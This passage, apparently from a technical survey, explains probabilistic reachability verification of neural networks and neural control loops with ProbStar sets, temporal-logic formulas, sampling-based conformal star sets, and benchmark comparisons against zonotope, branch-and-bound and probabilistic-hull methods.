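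Two bounds take much less computation. The probability of the union is at least that of the most probable alternative, as Tran notes, and at most the sum of the probabilities of all the alternatives, capped at the probability of the trace. It is better to apply these bounds to each trace separately and then add the results. In the example, this gives a lower bound of 0.3413 + 0.4772 = 0.8186, which is exact here because the alternatives are nested. Taking the most probable of all six alternatives would give only 0.4772. For both traces, the sum over the alternatives exceeds the probability of the trace, so the upper bound is 0.9545, which is no better than the trivial one.

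Stopping the inclusion-exclusion formula after the single terms also gives an upper bound on the probability, and stopping after the pairs gives a lower bound. For the fast cars, these bounds are 0.6315 and 0.2426, both looser than the simple bounds of 0.4772 and 0.3413.

Often the engineer can avoid the overlaps by rewriting the formula. For "eventually", each alternative can specify the first step at which the predicate holds:

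- e₀ ≤ 0.25
- e₀ > 0.25 and e₁ ≤ 0.25
- e₀ > 0.25, e₁ > 0.25 and e₂ ≤ 0.25

For the fast cars, these are the intervals from 0 to 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.5, and from 0.5 to 1. Their probabilities, 0.0987, 0.0928 and 0.1499, add up to 0.3413 (after rounding) without any corrections. The method takes n integrals instead of 2ⁿ − 1. It works for "until" too if every alternative also requires ψ to be false at the earlier steps of the window. Both cases stay this simple only if the target is a single predicate, because the negation of a group of predicates is itself a list of alternatives.

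The long-spell formula falls between these cases. Its alternatives are "unsafe from step t to step t + 5" for each t from 0 to T, and neighbouring ones overlap heavily, since a spell of eight steps satisfies three of them. For t ≥ 1, adding the condition that the distance was safe at step t − 1 makes each alternative describe the start of a spell. Two alternatives can then hold together only if their starting steps are at least seven apart, because the first spell has to end before the second begins. For T = 30, at most five long spells fit into the window. The inclusion-exclusion formula then has 31 single terms, 300 pairs, 969 triples, 715 groups of four and 21 groups of five, 2,036 in all. The program can skip the other two billion terms because they are zero.

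### Nested operators

Nesting "eventually" inside "always" makes the number of alternatives grow exponentially with the number of starting steps. For example, the recovery rule G(0..10) F(0..5) s, where s means that the distance is safe, has 11 starting steps. For each one, the distance must be safe in at least one of six steps. Multiplying out these choices gives 6¹¹, or about 363 million, alternatives for every trace.

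Most of the alternatives are redundant. If the distance is safe at steps 5 and 10, each of the 11 windows contains a safe step, so the program can drop all longer alternatives that include these two steps. It can also drop any alternative whose inequalities have no common solution. But a program that writes out the whole list before pruning it may run out of memory.

The negated rule is far simpler, with only 11 alternatives. It is F(0..10) G(0..5) u, where u means that the distance is unsafe. This is the long-spell formula for T = 10. Written in terms of the beginnings of spells, it needs 11 single terms and 10 pairs for each trace. The probability of the recovery rule is the probability of the starting set minus the probability of the negated rule.

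Computing the probability of the negated formula also improves accuracy when violations are rare. A relative error of 0.4% in a satisfaction probability of 0.95 is an absolute error of almost 0.004, which would hide any smaller violation probability. The same relative error in a violation probability of one in a million is an absolute error of only four in a billion.

For the persistence rule F(0..30) G(0..20) (29.5 ≤ speed ≤ 30.5), the original formula is better to expand than its negation because it has 31 alternatives with 42 inequalities each, while the negation has about 10⁵⁰ alternatives. In general, the program can count the alternatives for a formula and its negation before expanding either.

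If both lists are too long, a program can divide the trace directly. It picks a predicate, cuts the ProbStar along the predicate's boundary, and simplifies the formula on each side, where the predicate is known to be true or false. It repeats this on each piece until the formula reduces to true or false. The pieces do not overlap, so the program adds the probabilities of those on which the formula is true.

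This is the same operation as a ReLU cut, and geometry limits the number of pieces. With two predicate variables, each predicate's boundary is a straight line. The recovery rule refers to 16 time steps, and 16 lines divide the plane into at most 137 regions, so each trace needs at most 137 pieces, compared with 363 million alternatives. With four variables the limit is 2,517. New random disturbances at every step add more variables, which raises the limit steeply and shrinks the advantage.

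### Bounds from over-approximate traces

All of this assumes that α determines the trajectory. If the analysis encloses a neuron in a triangle, a single α allows many trajectories. The probability of the set of α for which at least one of these trajectories satisfies the formula is then an upper bound on the probability that the formula holds.

For a requirement, an upper bound on the probability of satisfaction is the optimistic side. The lower bound comes from the negation. The program computes the probability that at least one allowed trajectory violates the formula, which is an upper bound on the real probability of violation, and subtracts it from the probability of the starting set. If q is that probability and P⁺ denotes an upper bound computed in this way,

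q − P⁺(¬φ) ≤ P(φ) ≤ P⁺(φ).

Suppose the speed controller has to bring the excess to 0.25 m/s or less at step 1. The real next excess is 0.5α for cars that start too fast, so the requirement holds for α up to 0.5, with probability 0.6687. In the over-approximate analysis, the next excess is α − 0.5y, and the triangle allows any y that satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ α, y ≤ (α + 2)/2.

The requirement α − 0.5y ≤ 0.25 is the same as y ≥ 2α − 0.5. Some allowed y satisfies it if 2α − 0.5 is at most (α + 2)/2, which means α ≤ 1, so the upper bound is 0.8186. The negation is easiest to satisfy with the smallest allowed y, which equals the neuron's true output. A violation is possible only for α above 0.5, which has probability 0.2858, so the lower bound is 0.9545 − 0.2858 = 0.6687.

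The true probability lies between 0.6687 and 0.8186, and here the lower bound happens to be exact. To cover the whole Gaussian, the engineer adds the truncated mass of 0.0455 to the upper bound, which raises it to 0.8641. Splitting the neuron at zero would close the gap between 0.6687 and 0.8186 but would not remove the 0.0455.

The example removed y by comparing its lower and upper limits, a procedure called Fourier-Motzkin elimination. With many neurons, this can produce an enormous number of inequalities, because every lower limit on a variable combines with every upper limit. A program can drop some of these inequalities. This enlarges the set of α, so the result is still a valid upper bound, though a looser one.

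StarV's approximate mode also returns lower and upper bounds on the probability, which Tran and colleagues compute from the same normal form. This mode saves time by discarding low-probability ProbStars, not by enclosing each neuron's activation function in a triangle.

### Cruise control: 0.9512 at every horizon

Tran and colleagues compared ProbStarTL with the neurosymbolic method of Hashemi and colleagues, which turns a temporal formula into a network. The comparison applied both methods to the cruise controller, using a formula from the earlier paper.

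| Steps | ProbStarTL: probability | Time | Neurosymbolic: robustness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9512 | 1.8 s | 26.9 to 48.2 | 13.5 s |
| 20 | 0.9512 | 5.9 s | 26.9 to 48.2 | 76.0 s |
| 30 | 0.9512 | 9.1 s | 26.9 to 48.2 | 137.2 s |
| 50 | 0.9512 | 29.0 s | 24.1 to 44.3 | 356.7 s |

Because the robustness intervals are all positive, the missing 4.88% is probably probability mass removed by truncation rather than a failure rate. The yearly competition's version of the benchmark supports this, since its uncertain starting values are the position and speed of each car. These would be the four variables whose truncation at 2.5 standard deviations leaves 0.9512. The starting margin in that version runs from 26.7 to 48 metres, which is close to the first three robustness intervals. The robustness is therefore probably the distance margin in metres, and both methods probably used a similar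 starting set.

Tran and colleagues do not give the input probability for the cruise controller or describe the starting distribution, so this explanation is an inference, though a well-supported one. If it is correct, the probability over the whole Gaussian lies between 0.9512 and 1. A wider starting set would narrow this range. For example, truncating the four variables at 4 standard deviations would raise the lower end to 0.9997 if the formula still holds on the larger set.

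ProbStarTL was 8 to 15 times as fast as the neurosymbolic method. Tran and colleagues attribute this to ProbStarTL doing the reachability analysis separately from checking the formula. When the number of steps increased from 10 to 50, the time grew about 16-fold for ProbStarTL and 26-fold for the neurosymbolic method.

However, the two methods solve different problems, and the comparison covers only one network and one formula, probably an easy case for ProbStarTL. When every trajectory satisfies the formula, the result is the total probability of the traces. A formula that holds on only part of each trace can require many more integrals, and these timings do not cover that case.

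### Cruise control: a probability that falls when it should not

Tran's results for the long-spell formula, F(0..T) (u ∧ G(0..5) u), decrease from T = 20 to T = 30, although a longer window can only add satisfying trajectories. The slides give a range for each horizon.

| T | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.37 in a billion | 3.41 in a billion |
| 20 | 1.902% | 1.907% |
| 30 | 1.21% | 1.25% |

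The probability increases by a factor of more than five million from T = 10 to T = 20. This looks suspicious but is possible, because Gaussian tails are so thin that a moderate change in the margin changes the probability enormously. For a single normally distributed margin, the two probabilities correspond to limits about 5.8 and 2.1 standard deviations from the mean. If the lead car is braking, the following car could lose that much of its margin in ten steps. Simulation could easily confirm the value for T = 20, but for T = 10 the event would occur on average only once in about 300 million runs.

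The ranges do not explain the decrease from T = 20 to T = 30. The upper value for T = 30 is about 0.65 percentage points below the lower value for T = 20, a gap much wider than either range. Switching from joint to conditional probabilities would not remove the decrease, because it divides both results by the same number.

How the program treats the last steps could explain the decrease. The formula refers to steps up to T + 5. If the program stops at step T and counts the steps after T as unsafe, a car that is unsafe only at step T satisfies the formula. There may well be more such cars at step 20 than at step 30. If the program instead ignores spells that do not fit in the run, the probability still cannot fall as T grows.

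Discarded ProbStars might also explain the discrepancy. Longer runs divide the same starting set into more and smaller stars, so a fixed threshold removes more of them. This can reduce the lower bound, but a correct upper bound would include the discarded probability and could not drop below the true value. Similarly, a lower bound that uses only the largest alternative of all traces can fall when later cuts divide that alternative into smaller pieces, but this could not push a correct upper bound below the true value. Tran may also have used different starting sets for the three horizons. The slides do not show which of these explanations is right.

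An engineer can rule out most of these causes by computing the traces once, up to step 35, and evaluating the formula for T = 10, 20 and 30 on the same stored ProbStars. The satisfying sets are then nested by construction. If the probability still falls by more than the integration error, the fault is in how the formula is expanded or how overlaps are handled.

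## Keeping the computation within time and memory

A program has to compute every trace of the loop before it can evaluate a temporal formula, and whether the analysis finishes often depends on the number of traces. A neuron is unstable if its input changes sign within the current ProbStar, and each unstable neuron can split one set into two.

The number of sets can vary widely even among the ACAS Xu networks, which each have 300 ReLU neurons and compute a score for each of five advisories. Network 1-6 violates property 2 if "clear of conflict" gets the highest score. Tran and colleagues' exact analysis of this case ended with 376,352 sets, about as many as 18 or 19 neurons would produce if each split every set. Their analysis of network 1-7 and property 3 ended with only 500.

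These networks make a single decision, whereas a controller makes one at every step. If each ProbStar splits into 1.1 pieces per step on average, one starting set becomes 117 traces after 50 steps. With 1.2 pieces it becomes 9,100 traces, and with 1.5 it becomes 638 million. Random disturbances usually increase the number of pieces per step.

A program may run out of memory before it runs out of time. With six state variables, 104 predicate variables and 100 inequalities, a trace over 50 steps takes about 340 kilobytes, so 100,000 traces need about 34 gigabytes. The program can save much of this memory by storing only one copy of the initial steps that several traces share. It can also follow one trace to the end, add its probability to the total, delete it and return to the last split. This keeps few sets in memory at a time but does not reduce computing time.

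Each set also requires an integration. In *Linear-Cost Vecchia Approximation of Multivariate Normal Probabilities*, Cao and Katzfuss (2023) sped up the minimax tilting method so that its running time grows linearly with the number of variables. They approximate the dependence between the variables, and the resulting error is often negligible next to the sampling error. This makes the method attractive for long runs with many disturbances, but the approximation error has no guaranteed bound.

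### Dropping improbable sets

StarV reduces the number of sets by filtering out every intermediate ProbStar whose probability is below a threshold the user chooses. The remaining sets give a lower bound on the probability of an event. StarV adds all the dropped probability to this bound to get the upper bound, since every dropped input might lead to the event.

In the speed controller with random disturbances, for example, the excess speed changes from positive to negative in the first step with probability 0.0273 and from negative to positive with probability 0.0137, so it changes sign with probability 0.0410. A threshold of 0.02 removes the less probable of these two traces and gives bounds of 0.0273 and 0.0410. A threshold of 0.03 removes both, and the lower bound falls to zero. Filtering often removes the sets that contain a rare event.

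For network 1-6 and property 2, Tran and colleagues compared an exact run with a filtered one.

| | No filtering | Threshold of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Output sets | 376,352 | 4,874 |
| Output sets with violations | 80,621 | 2,662 |
| Violation probability | 9.07 in a million | 3.88 in a million to 5.4% |
| Time | 1,287 s | 228 s |

The filtered run ended with 1/77 as many sets as the unfiltered run but was only 5.6 times as fast, partly because the program has to estimate the probabilities of intermediate sets to filter them. Across the ACAS Xu tests, filtering made runs at most about ten times as fast.

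The upper bound is almost 6,000 times the exact result, and nearly all of it is the total probability of the dropped sets. Each dropped set had a probability below 1 in 100,000, so the program must have dropped at least 5,383. The final sets of the exact run have an average probability of 2.6 in a million, so this threshold was high for this network. Filtering reduces accuracy much less when a few large sets hold most of the probability. For network 1-9 and property 4, filtering cut the number of sets from 471 to 142, and both bounds still matched the exact result to six digits.

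With a fixed threshold, the user cannot know in advance how much probability the program will drop. A program could instead limit the total, for example to 0.001, and drop the least probable sets until it reaches that limit. The bounds would then be at most 0.001 apart. In a loop, the limit applies to the whole run, which leaves 0.00002 for each of 50 steps if it is divided evenly. Measuring a violation probability of a few in a million would require a limit much smaller than 0.001, so the program could drop very little.

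Adding up the probabilities also works as a check on a filtered run if the total includes the dropped sets. For network 1-7, where the filtered upper bound was too low, 0.0013 is missing from the total.

### The conflict with random sampling

For network 1-6, Tran and colleagues found only four violations in ten million random inputs, while the exact result would give about 91. Chance does not explain the difference, because if the exact result were right for the inputs they sampled, the probability of finding four or fewer would be about 10⁻³³. The 95% confidence interval for the violation rate in their sampling is 0.1 to 1.0 per million inputs.

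One possible explanation is that the samples came from a different distribution. The paper gives the number of samples but not how the program drew them. If it drew them uniformly from the input box, it sampled the middle of the box less often than a Gaussian would. With five inputs and limits at three standard deviations, the Gaussian density at the exact centre is about 79 times the uniform density. Uniform sampling could explain a factor of 23 only if the violating inputs typically lie about 1.6 standard deviations from the centre, compared with 3.9 for a typical uniformly drawn point. If the violations were near a face of the box, uniform sampling would have found more of them than Gaussian sampling.

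Integration error is another possible explanation, because the published exact results for this case range from 6.8 to 18.7 in a million. But all of them are far above 1.0 in a million, so random noise alone could not explain them, and the estimates would need a common bias. An equal error of about 0.1 in a billion in every star could explain the exact run, but it would add only 0.3 in a million across the 2,662 stars of the filtered run, where the lower bound is 3.88 in a million. The errors would therefore have to be much larger in the stars that survive filtering.

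If sets overlapped, the program would count some violating inputs more than once. To explain the whole difference, it would have to count each violating input about 23 times on average. Exact splitting should prevent this, because the pieces share only boundaries. For networks 1-7 and 1-9, where every input meets the condition under test, the total probability of all the sets matches the input probability to six digits, so overlaps cannot be a general fault of the program. The paper gives no such total for network 1-6.

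The published results do not clearly settle which of these explanations is right, but two tests that need little computation could. Checking where the 80,621 violating input sets lie in the box would test the first explanation. Drawing 100 million inputs from the stated Gaussian would take about 37 minutes at the reported speed and should produce about 900 violations if the exact result is right. Tran and colleagues warn that sampling may run into memory problems when violations are rare, but a program that only counts violations does not have to store the samples.

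NNenum found a violation in only 1.6 seconds because it stops at the first counterexample. An engineer who just needs to know whether a network can fail should start with a tool like this.

### Large linear plants

A plant with many state variables takes a lot of time and memory to verify, even if no neuron splits a set. Models of heat flow or vibration, for example, may have thousands of variables. A linear plant without inputs moves from state x to state e^(Ah)x in time h, where A is the matrix that describes the plant's motion. With 10,000 state variables, e^(Ah) can have 100 million nonzero entries, which take up 800 megabytes at 8 bytes each, even if most entries of A are zero.

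A ProbStar requires only the matrix's products with the centre and with each direction, not the whole matrix. The Krylov subspace method approximates these products one vector at a time.

1. Compute v, Av, A²v and so on, up to perhaps 30 vectors, and turn them into perpendicular vectors of length one. These are the columns of a matrix Q.
2. Compute the small matrix H = QᵀAQ, which describes how A acts within the space of these 30 vectors.
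3. Compute e^(Hh), multiply its first column by Q and by the length of v, and use the result as an approximation of e^(Ah)v.

Multiplying a vector by A takes little time if most of A's entries are zero, and the only matrix exponential to compute is that of a 30 × 30 matrix.

Projection reduces memory use. A formula usually refers to only a few quantities y = Kx, such as the temperature at one point, so the program stores KV instead of the directions V. With 10,000 state variables, ten random variables, 1,000 time steps and one quantity of interest, storing KV takes 80 kilobytes instead of the 800 megabytes needed for V.

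Tran and colleagues combined both techniques to compute the probabilities of ProbStarTL formulas for their nine large linear systems, which contain no neural network and so have only one trace each. The results are exact only up to the Krylov approximation error. A strict proof would have to bound this error and allow for it in every predicate.

The same idea could work for a neural control loop. At each step, the quantities that the controller measures and the formula uses depend on the starting state and on all earlier commands:

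yⱼ = KΦʲx₀ + KΦʲ⁻¹Γu₀ + … + KΓuⱼ₋₁.

Here Φ = e^(Ah), and Γ describes the effect of a command held for one step. A program could compute the matrices in this formula once and then run the loop without storing the full state. The size of the plant would affect only that first computation, but the network would still split the sets.

### Checking a robot while it works

When a robot works near people, verification must finish before the robot takes its next few steps. In *Perception-based Runtime Monitoring and Verification for Human-Robot Construction Systems*, Pramanik, Choi and colleagues therefore run a quick check first and use a ProbStar analysis where that check is inconclusive.

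A camera locates the worker, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, predicts the worker's path over the next few steps. The monitor computes the robustness of an STL requirement on the distance between worker and robot. If the robustness is negative, the robot stops and turns away, or stays where it is if the worker is straight ahead. If the robustness is close to zero, small errors in the estimated positions could change the verdict, so the program computes ProbStars for the future positions of the worker and robot and estimates the probability of a collision.

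This analysis takes little computation because its motion models are linear and contain no neural network. Each step is an affine map, so the robot and the worker each need only one ProbStar per step.

Some of the simplifications make the probabilities less reliable. For example, the robot's model calculates the direction of travel from the current estimate of its heading, so uncertainty about the heading does not widen the spread of predicted positions. A heading error of 5 degrees puts the robot 17 centimetres to the side of its expected path after two metres.

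The published formula for the Kalman filter also leaves out the noise of the new measurement. In one dimension, it replaces the predicted position x with (1 − g)x + gz, where z is the measurement and g is a weight. If the prediction and measurement both have a variance of 1, the best weight is 0.5 and the combined estimate should have a variance of 0.5. Applying the formula to the ProbStar of x gives a variance of only 0.25. Adding a predicate variable for the measurement noise would correct this.

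Pramanik and colleagues compute a collision probability for each step. The simple bounds for overlapping alternatives apply here too, so if each of five steps has a 2% collision probability, the probability of a collision somewhere along the path is between 2% and 10%. A ProbStarTL formula with "eventually" could narrow this range by tracking which trajectories collide at which steps.

Tran and colleagues cite related work on vehicles by Brown, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), which also builds the motion model from sensor data. As of 2025, Tran and colleagues had not fully integrated either method into StarV.

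### Other bounds for a single network

Several methods divide the inputs into boxes because the probability of a box is easy to compute. They avoid both splitting sets at neurons and integrating over slanted polytopes.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025, an earlier version of their conference paper) describes a program that starts with one box covering the whole input space. The program bounds the network's output over each box. If the bounds prove that every input in the box satisfies the requirement, the program adds the box's probability to the lower bound on the probability of satisfaction. If they prove that every input violates it, the program subtracts the box's probability from the upper bound. It then splits the most probable undecided boxes and repeats. Boxes may extend to infinity, so the method needs no truncation.

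The inputs can follow any distribution for which the probability of a box has a formula, including discrete distributions and mixtures. For correlated Gaussians, the program works with independent variables and adds a linear map in front of the network that turns them into the correlated inputs. Boetius and colleagues proved that the bounds are always valid. They also proved that the bounds converge to the true probability if the rules for choosing and splitting boxes are suitable and the inputs exactly on the boundary of the requirement have probability zero. Their proofs do not cover rounding errors.

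For ACAS Xu network 4-3 and uniformly distributed inputs, they bounded the probability of violating property 2 between 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds and between 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. Another tool took almost nine hours to compute the exact value, 1.43%. The early bounds are useful, but running 360 times as long narrowed the gap between them only by a factor of 4.4. At that rate, narrowing the gap to one in a million would take impractically long.

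Splitting at neurons, as *BaB-prob* does, is standard in the best verifiers that don't compute probabilities. Boetius and colleagues see it as promising but difficult, because the resulting regions are not boxes and so take a lot of computation to integrate over. Integrating over ProbStars is difficult for the same reason.

The zonotope method of Goubault and Putot also handles non-Gaussian inputs. It describes each input by a lower and an upper limit on its cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that the input stays below each value. The program turns these limits into weighted intervals, and the resulting bounds hold for every distribution between the limits.

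The choice of intervals strongly affects the result. Goubault and Putot chose them by hand for the ACAS Xu networks, and on network 1-6 they got an upper bound of 2.0% in 46 seconds. An automatic procedure that refines the intervals gave 2.8% in 112 seconds. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) addresses the method's tendency to give overly wide bounds.

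Li and colleagues try to place the boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls, more efficiently. Their program takes the most probable undecided box and tests random points in it, keeping mainly those close to the border between safe and unsafe outputs. It uses these points to build a regression tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about single inputs, which divides the box into smaller ones along the border. A separate verifier checks which new boxes are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The bounds stay valid because the samples only guide the division.

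In the ACAS Xu tests, the program stopped when no undecided box had a probability above 1 in 100,000. Like a filtering threshold, this rule does not limit the total probability of the undecided boxes. On network 1-6 that total was 1.5%, so there must have been at least 1,500 of them.

The next table compares bounds on the probability of violating property 2. The ProbStar results are from 2023.

| Network | ProbStars, exact | ProbStars, filtered | Zonotopes | Hulls |
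|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0.0019% | 0.0003% to 5.3% | 0 to 2.0% | 0 to 1.5% |
| 2-2 | 3.5% | 2.0% to 9.4% | 0.4% to 8.1% | 0.8% to 7.6% |
| 3-1 | 4.5% | 3.1% to 7.3% | 1.7% to 8.8% | 2.8% to 7.7% |
| 3-7 | 0.40% | 0.23% to 7.5% | 0.006% to 13.6% | 0.01% to 7.6% |

On all nine networks with results from every method, the exact ProbStar result lies within the bounds from zonotopes and hulls. This is reassuring for the larger probabilities, but the bounds are far too wide to reveal an error like the one suspected on network 1-6. The zonotope bounds were narrower than those from filtered ProbStars on three of the nine networks and wider on the other six. Goubault and Putot computed the zonotope bounds 3.5 to 10 times as fast, on a slightly weaker computer.

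### How much faster are the hulls?

Li and colleagues report that network 1-6 is safe with a probability between 0.9847 and 1.0000, computed in 47 seconds. For filtered ProbStars, they report a probability between 0.9337 and 0.9972, computed in 316 seconds. The ProbStar upper bound cannot be right, because it would mean that at least 0.28% of inputs violate the property, about 300 times the share in StarV's exact result.

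The lower bound of 0.9337 agrees with the 2023 ProbStar results, since it is 1 minus the upper bound on violations (0.0528) and the truncated mass (0.0134). The matching upper bound would be 1 minus 2.8 in a million, or about 0.999997, but the printed value is 0.997192. This is probably a copying error, because dropping three nines from 0.999997192 gives exactly the printed value. StarV's 2025 results, converted in the same way, give 0.9327 to 0.999996.

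The speed comparison also needs caution. The hull program ran on a graphics processor, while ProbStar ran on an ordinary processor. Li and colleagues also tried 250 combinations of settings on network 1-6 with this same property, then used the best combination for all the networks. The hulls were 6.8 times as fast as ProbStar on network 1-6, but only 1.1 to 3 times as fast on the other eight networks. A comparison without parallel computing looks more favourable to the hulls, but every ProbStar time in it is 8.996 times the parallel time, so Li and colleagues probably calculated these times instead of measuring them.

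The hull bounds are narrower than the ProbStar bounds on all nine networks, partly because the ProbStar bounds include 0.0134 of truncated mass. Without that mass, the ProbStar bounds would be narrower on networks 3-1 and 3-7.

Li and colleagues also compared their method with branch and bound, which did not finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. But they used a version that always splits the longest side of a box, whereas Boetius and colleagues got their best results with a rule that estimates which split will tighten the bounds most. Branch and bound also provides valid bounds when stopped early. Li and colleagues did report such bounds for similar networks with tanh neurons, which ProbStar cannot analyse. For the tanh version of network 1-6, branch and bound left 6.0% undecided after 30 minutes, and the hulls left 1.8% after about four and a half minutes.

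### The rocket lander

The rocket-lander benchmark tests networks that land a rocket on a platform at sea. Each network has nine inputs and five layers of 20 ReLU neurons. When the rocket leans 6 to 20 degrees to one side and is in danger of tilting further, the network must turn the main engine or fire a side thruster to counter the tilt. Properties 1 and 2 cover the two directions of tilt.

The table lists the probability that each method left undecided, with the computing time.

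| Network and property | ProbStars, threshold 10⁻⁵ | Zonotopes | ProbStars, threshold 10⁻³ | Hulls, threshold 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, property 1 | 6.7% (1,159 s) | 3.4% (78 s) | 72% (141 s) | 65% (34 s) |
| 0, property 2 | 10.5% (2,216 s) | 1.4% (84 s) | 83% (225 s) | 27% (24 s) |
| 1, property 1 | 5.4% (1,230 s) | 2.0% (81 s) | 55% (225 s) | 23% (19 s) |
| 1, property 2 | 1.6% (449 s) | 0.06% (69 s) | 36% (117 s) | 8% (13 s) |

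The first two columns of results come from Goubault and Putot, the other two from Li and colleagues. (The ProbStar time of 225 seconds appears twice to the last digit, so one of the two is probably wrong.)

Raising the filtering threshold by a factor of 100 made the ProbStar analysis several times as fast but made its bounds almost useless. The exact analysis took between 25 minutes and 3.6 hours. It found a violation probability of less than 1 in 10 million for property 1 and no violation for property 2.

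The hulls clearly outperformed ProbStars at the same threshold, but the zonotopes left much less undecided than either and took less than 90 seconds. Li and colleagues did not include zonotopes in their comparison. The hull bounds cover the whole Gaussian while the zonotope bounds cover only a box, but this difference can account for at most about three percentage points, too little to change the ranking.

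### Loops and temporal formulas

ProbStarTL is the only method compared here that has been used to compute the probability that a neural control loop satisfies a temporal formula. The results for branch and bound, zonotopes and hulls cover only single networks. Even the rocket-lander properties concern one command in a given state, not whether the rocket lands safely.

The others could in principle do the same for an unrolled loop. Boetius and colleagues allow requirements built from linear functions, minima and maxima, which can express the robustness of an STL formula with linear predicates. Their program would then bound the probability that this robustness is at least zero.

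The number of random variables limits this approach. In a test with census data, the program of Boetius and colleagues needed less than half an hour for up to seven inputs but more than an hour for eight. A loop with four random starting values may be manageable. With 30 intervals for each value, the zonotope method would need 810,000 zonotopes, not many more than the 600,000 for ACAS Xu. Each would pass through 5,000 neurons over 50 steps of the cruise controller, compared with 300 neurons in ACAS Xu. If the time grows in proportion to the number of zonotopes and neurons, the calculation would take about 17 minutes, but the zonotopes would become less precise with every step.

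Two random disturbances per step raise the number of variables to 104. Dividing the range of each variable once would produce 2¹⁰⁴ boxes, or about 2 × 10³¹. A program that refines only the most probable boxes would avoid most of them, but it could still decide very little if many of the disturbances affect the result. ProbStars handle many variables better because they split only where a neuron or a predicate changes sign, but a long run with disturbances can still produce too many sets.

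## Building star sets from samples when exact analysis is out of reach

All the analyses so far require a network small enough to follow neuron by neuron, and those of control loops also require equations for the plant. A controller that works from camera images may have millions of neurons, and sometimes the only plant model is a simulator whose equations nobody can extract. An engineer can still run such a system many times and build a set from the results. The set contains most outputs rather than all, and the number of samples determines how strong the guarantee is.

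### From samples to a star set

The third version of the star-set tool NNV has a mode that builds star sets from samples for a single network. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, call it CP-Star, after conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past prediction errors to bound the next one. The user chooses a set of inputs and a probability distribution for sampling from it.

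1. It draws training inputs and runs the network on them.
2. It trains a surrogate, a much simpler model that imitates the network on these inputs.
3. It computes the surrogate's reachable set with the usual star methods.
4. It draws fresh inputs, called calibration samples, and compares the surrogate's output with the network's. Each sample gets one score, its largest error over all output coordinates, with each coordinate measured on a scale taken from the training data.
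5. It sorts the scores, picks one near the top, and enlarges the surrogate's set by the errors that this score allows.

If the surrogate's set is c + Vα and the chosen score allows an error of up to rᵢ in coordinate i, the enlarged set is

c + Vα + Eβ,

where E is a diagonal matrix with the entries rᵢ, and each new variable in β lies between −1 and 1. This is an ordinary star set, so the usual checks work on it.

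Suppose a car's real brakes are too complicated to model, and the one-neuron speed controller example serves as the surrogate. If the car starts with an excess speed of α, between 0 and 1 m/s, the surrogate predicts an excess of 0.5α one step later. With a chosen calibration error of 0.03 m/s, the enlarged set is 0.5α + 0.03β, which has a maximum of 0.53 m/s. A real car's excess speed could still be higher, but only if its prediction error is larger than nearly all those in the calibration data.

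The calibration samples must be new because the surrogate was fitted to the training samples, so its errors on them are misleadingly small. A poor surrogate leads to larger errors and therefore a larger set, but the guarantee still holds.

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, found that star analysis of a ReLU surrogate ran out of time or memory on large input sets, where many pixels of an image are perturbed at once. They replaced the surrogate with the original network plus a "clipping block", which keeps every output inside the convex hull of the training outputs. The hull is then the reachable set, and calibration only has to measure how far real outputs fall outside it. This method doesn't require training a surrogate or running star analysis on a network.

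### Coverage and confidence

The guarantee has two levels, coverage and confidence. Coverage is the probability that a new sample falls in the set. Because the set depends on the calibration samples, an unlucky draw can give a set with too little coverage. Confidence is the probability that the draw gives a set with enough coverage.

Let m be the number of calibration samples, and let the program choose the ℓ-th smallest score as its threshold. Suppose the set should miss at most a fraction ε of new samples, and let t be the score that a new sample exceeds with probability exactly ε. The chosen threshold is too low only if it lies below t, which means that at most m − ℓ calibration scores exceed t. Each score does so independently with probability ε, so the probability of a bad draw is

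Pr(at most m − ℓ of m samples exceed t) = Σ (m choose k) εᵏ(1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to m − ℓ.

*Probabilistic Verification Theory*, a page of VeriVITAL's NNV documentation, writes this sum as the probability that a Beta(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ) random variable is below 1 − ε. The confidence is 1 minus this probability. The result does not depend on the shape of the error distribution.

If the threshold is the second-largest score, only two terms remain:

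(1 − ε)ᵐ + mε(1 − ε)ᵐ⁻¹.

For ε = 0.001 and m = 9,230, the two terms are 0.0000976 and 0.0009018. Their sum is 0.0009994, just below 0.001, so the set has coverage of at least 0.999 with confidence of at least 0.999. With 9,229 samples, the sum would be slightly above 0.001. Using the largest score would require only 6,905 samples, but a single outlier could then make the set much larger.

Many papers on conformal prediction give a weaker, marginal guarantee, which averages over all possible calibration sets. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* that with 100 calibration samples and a marginal coverage of 95%, the set an engineer actually gets has less than 95% coverage in 43.6% of cases.

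Tumlin and colleagues tested CP-Star on TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images. They picked three of the benchmark's 72 properties at random and used 9,230 calibration samples for each. NNV first searched for violations with random inputs, then built the set and found that it did not touch the unsafe region. The three runs took 132, 112 and 111 seconds on a computer with a graphics processor, and NNV reported each time that the property holds. This verdict allows up to 0.1% of the sampled inputs to violate the property, which may be enough for an attacker who can choose the input.

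### How this differs from a ProbStar

CP-Star works with any network that the engineer can run and any distribution that the engineer can sample from. It doesn't need a formula for the distribution, whereas a ProbStar assumes a Gaussian. However, CP-Star's guarantee covers only a fraction of samples and carries a confidence level.

An exact ProbStar analysis can in principle return a violation probability of one in a million, if the numerical integration is accurate enough. Building a CP-Star that misses at most one input in a million, with a confidence of 0.999 and the second-largest score as the threshold, would require about 9.2 million calibration samples.

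NNV3's "probabilistic" mode is therefore unrelated to ProbStars. Neither ProbStars nor temporal logic appears among the features that Tumlin and colleagues listed in September 2026 or in VeriVITAL's *NNV 3.0 Summary*, the documentation's overview of new features. An engineer who wants to check a temporal formula on a CP-Star has to write the feasibility check separately. VeriVITAL's *Conformal Prediction Setup* gives default values of 0.99 for coverage and confidence, so a user who wants 0.999 must specify it.

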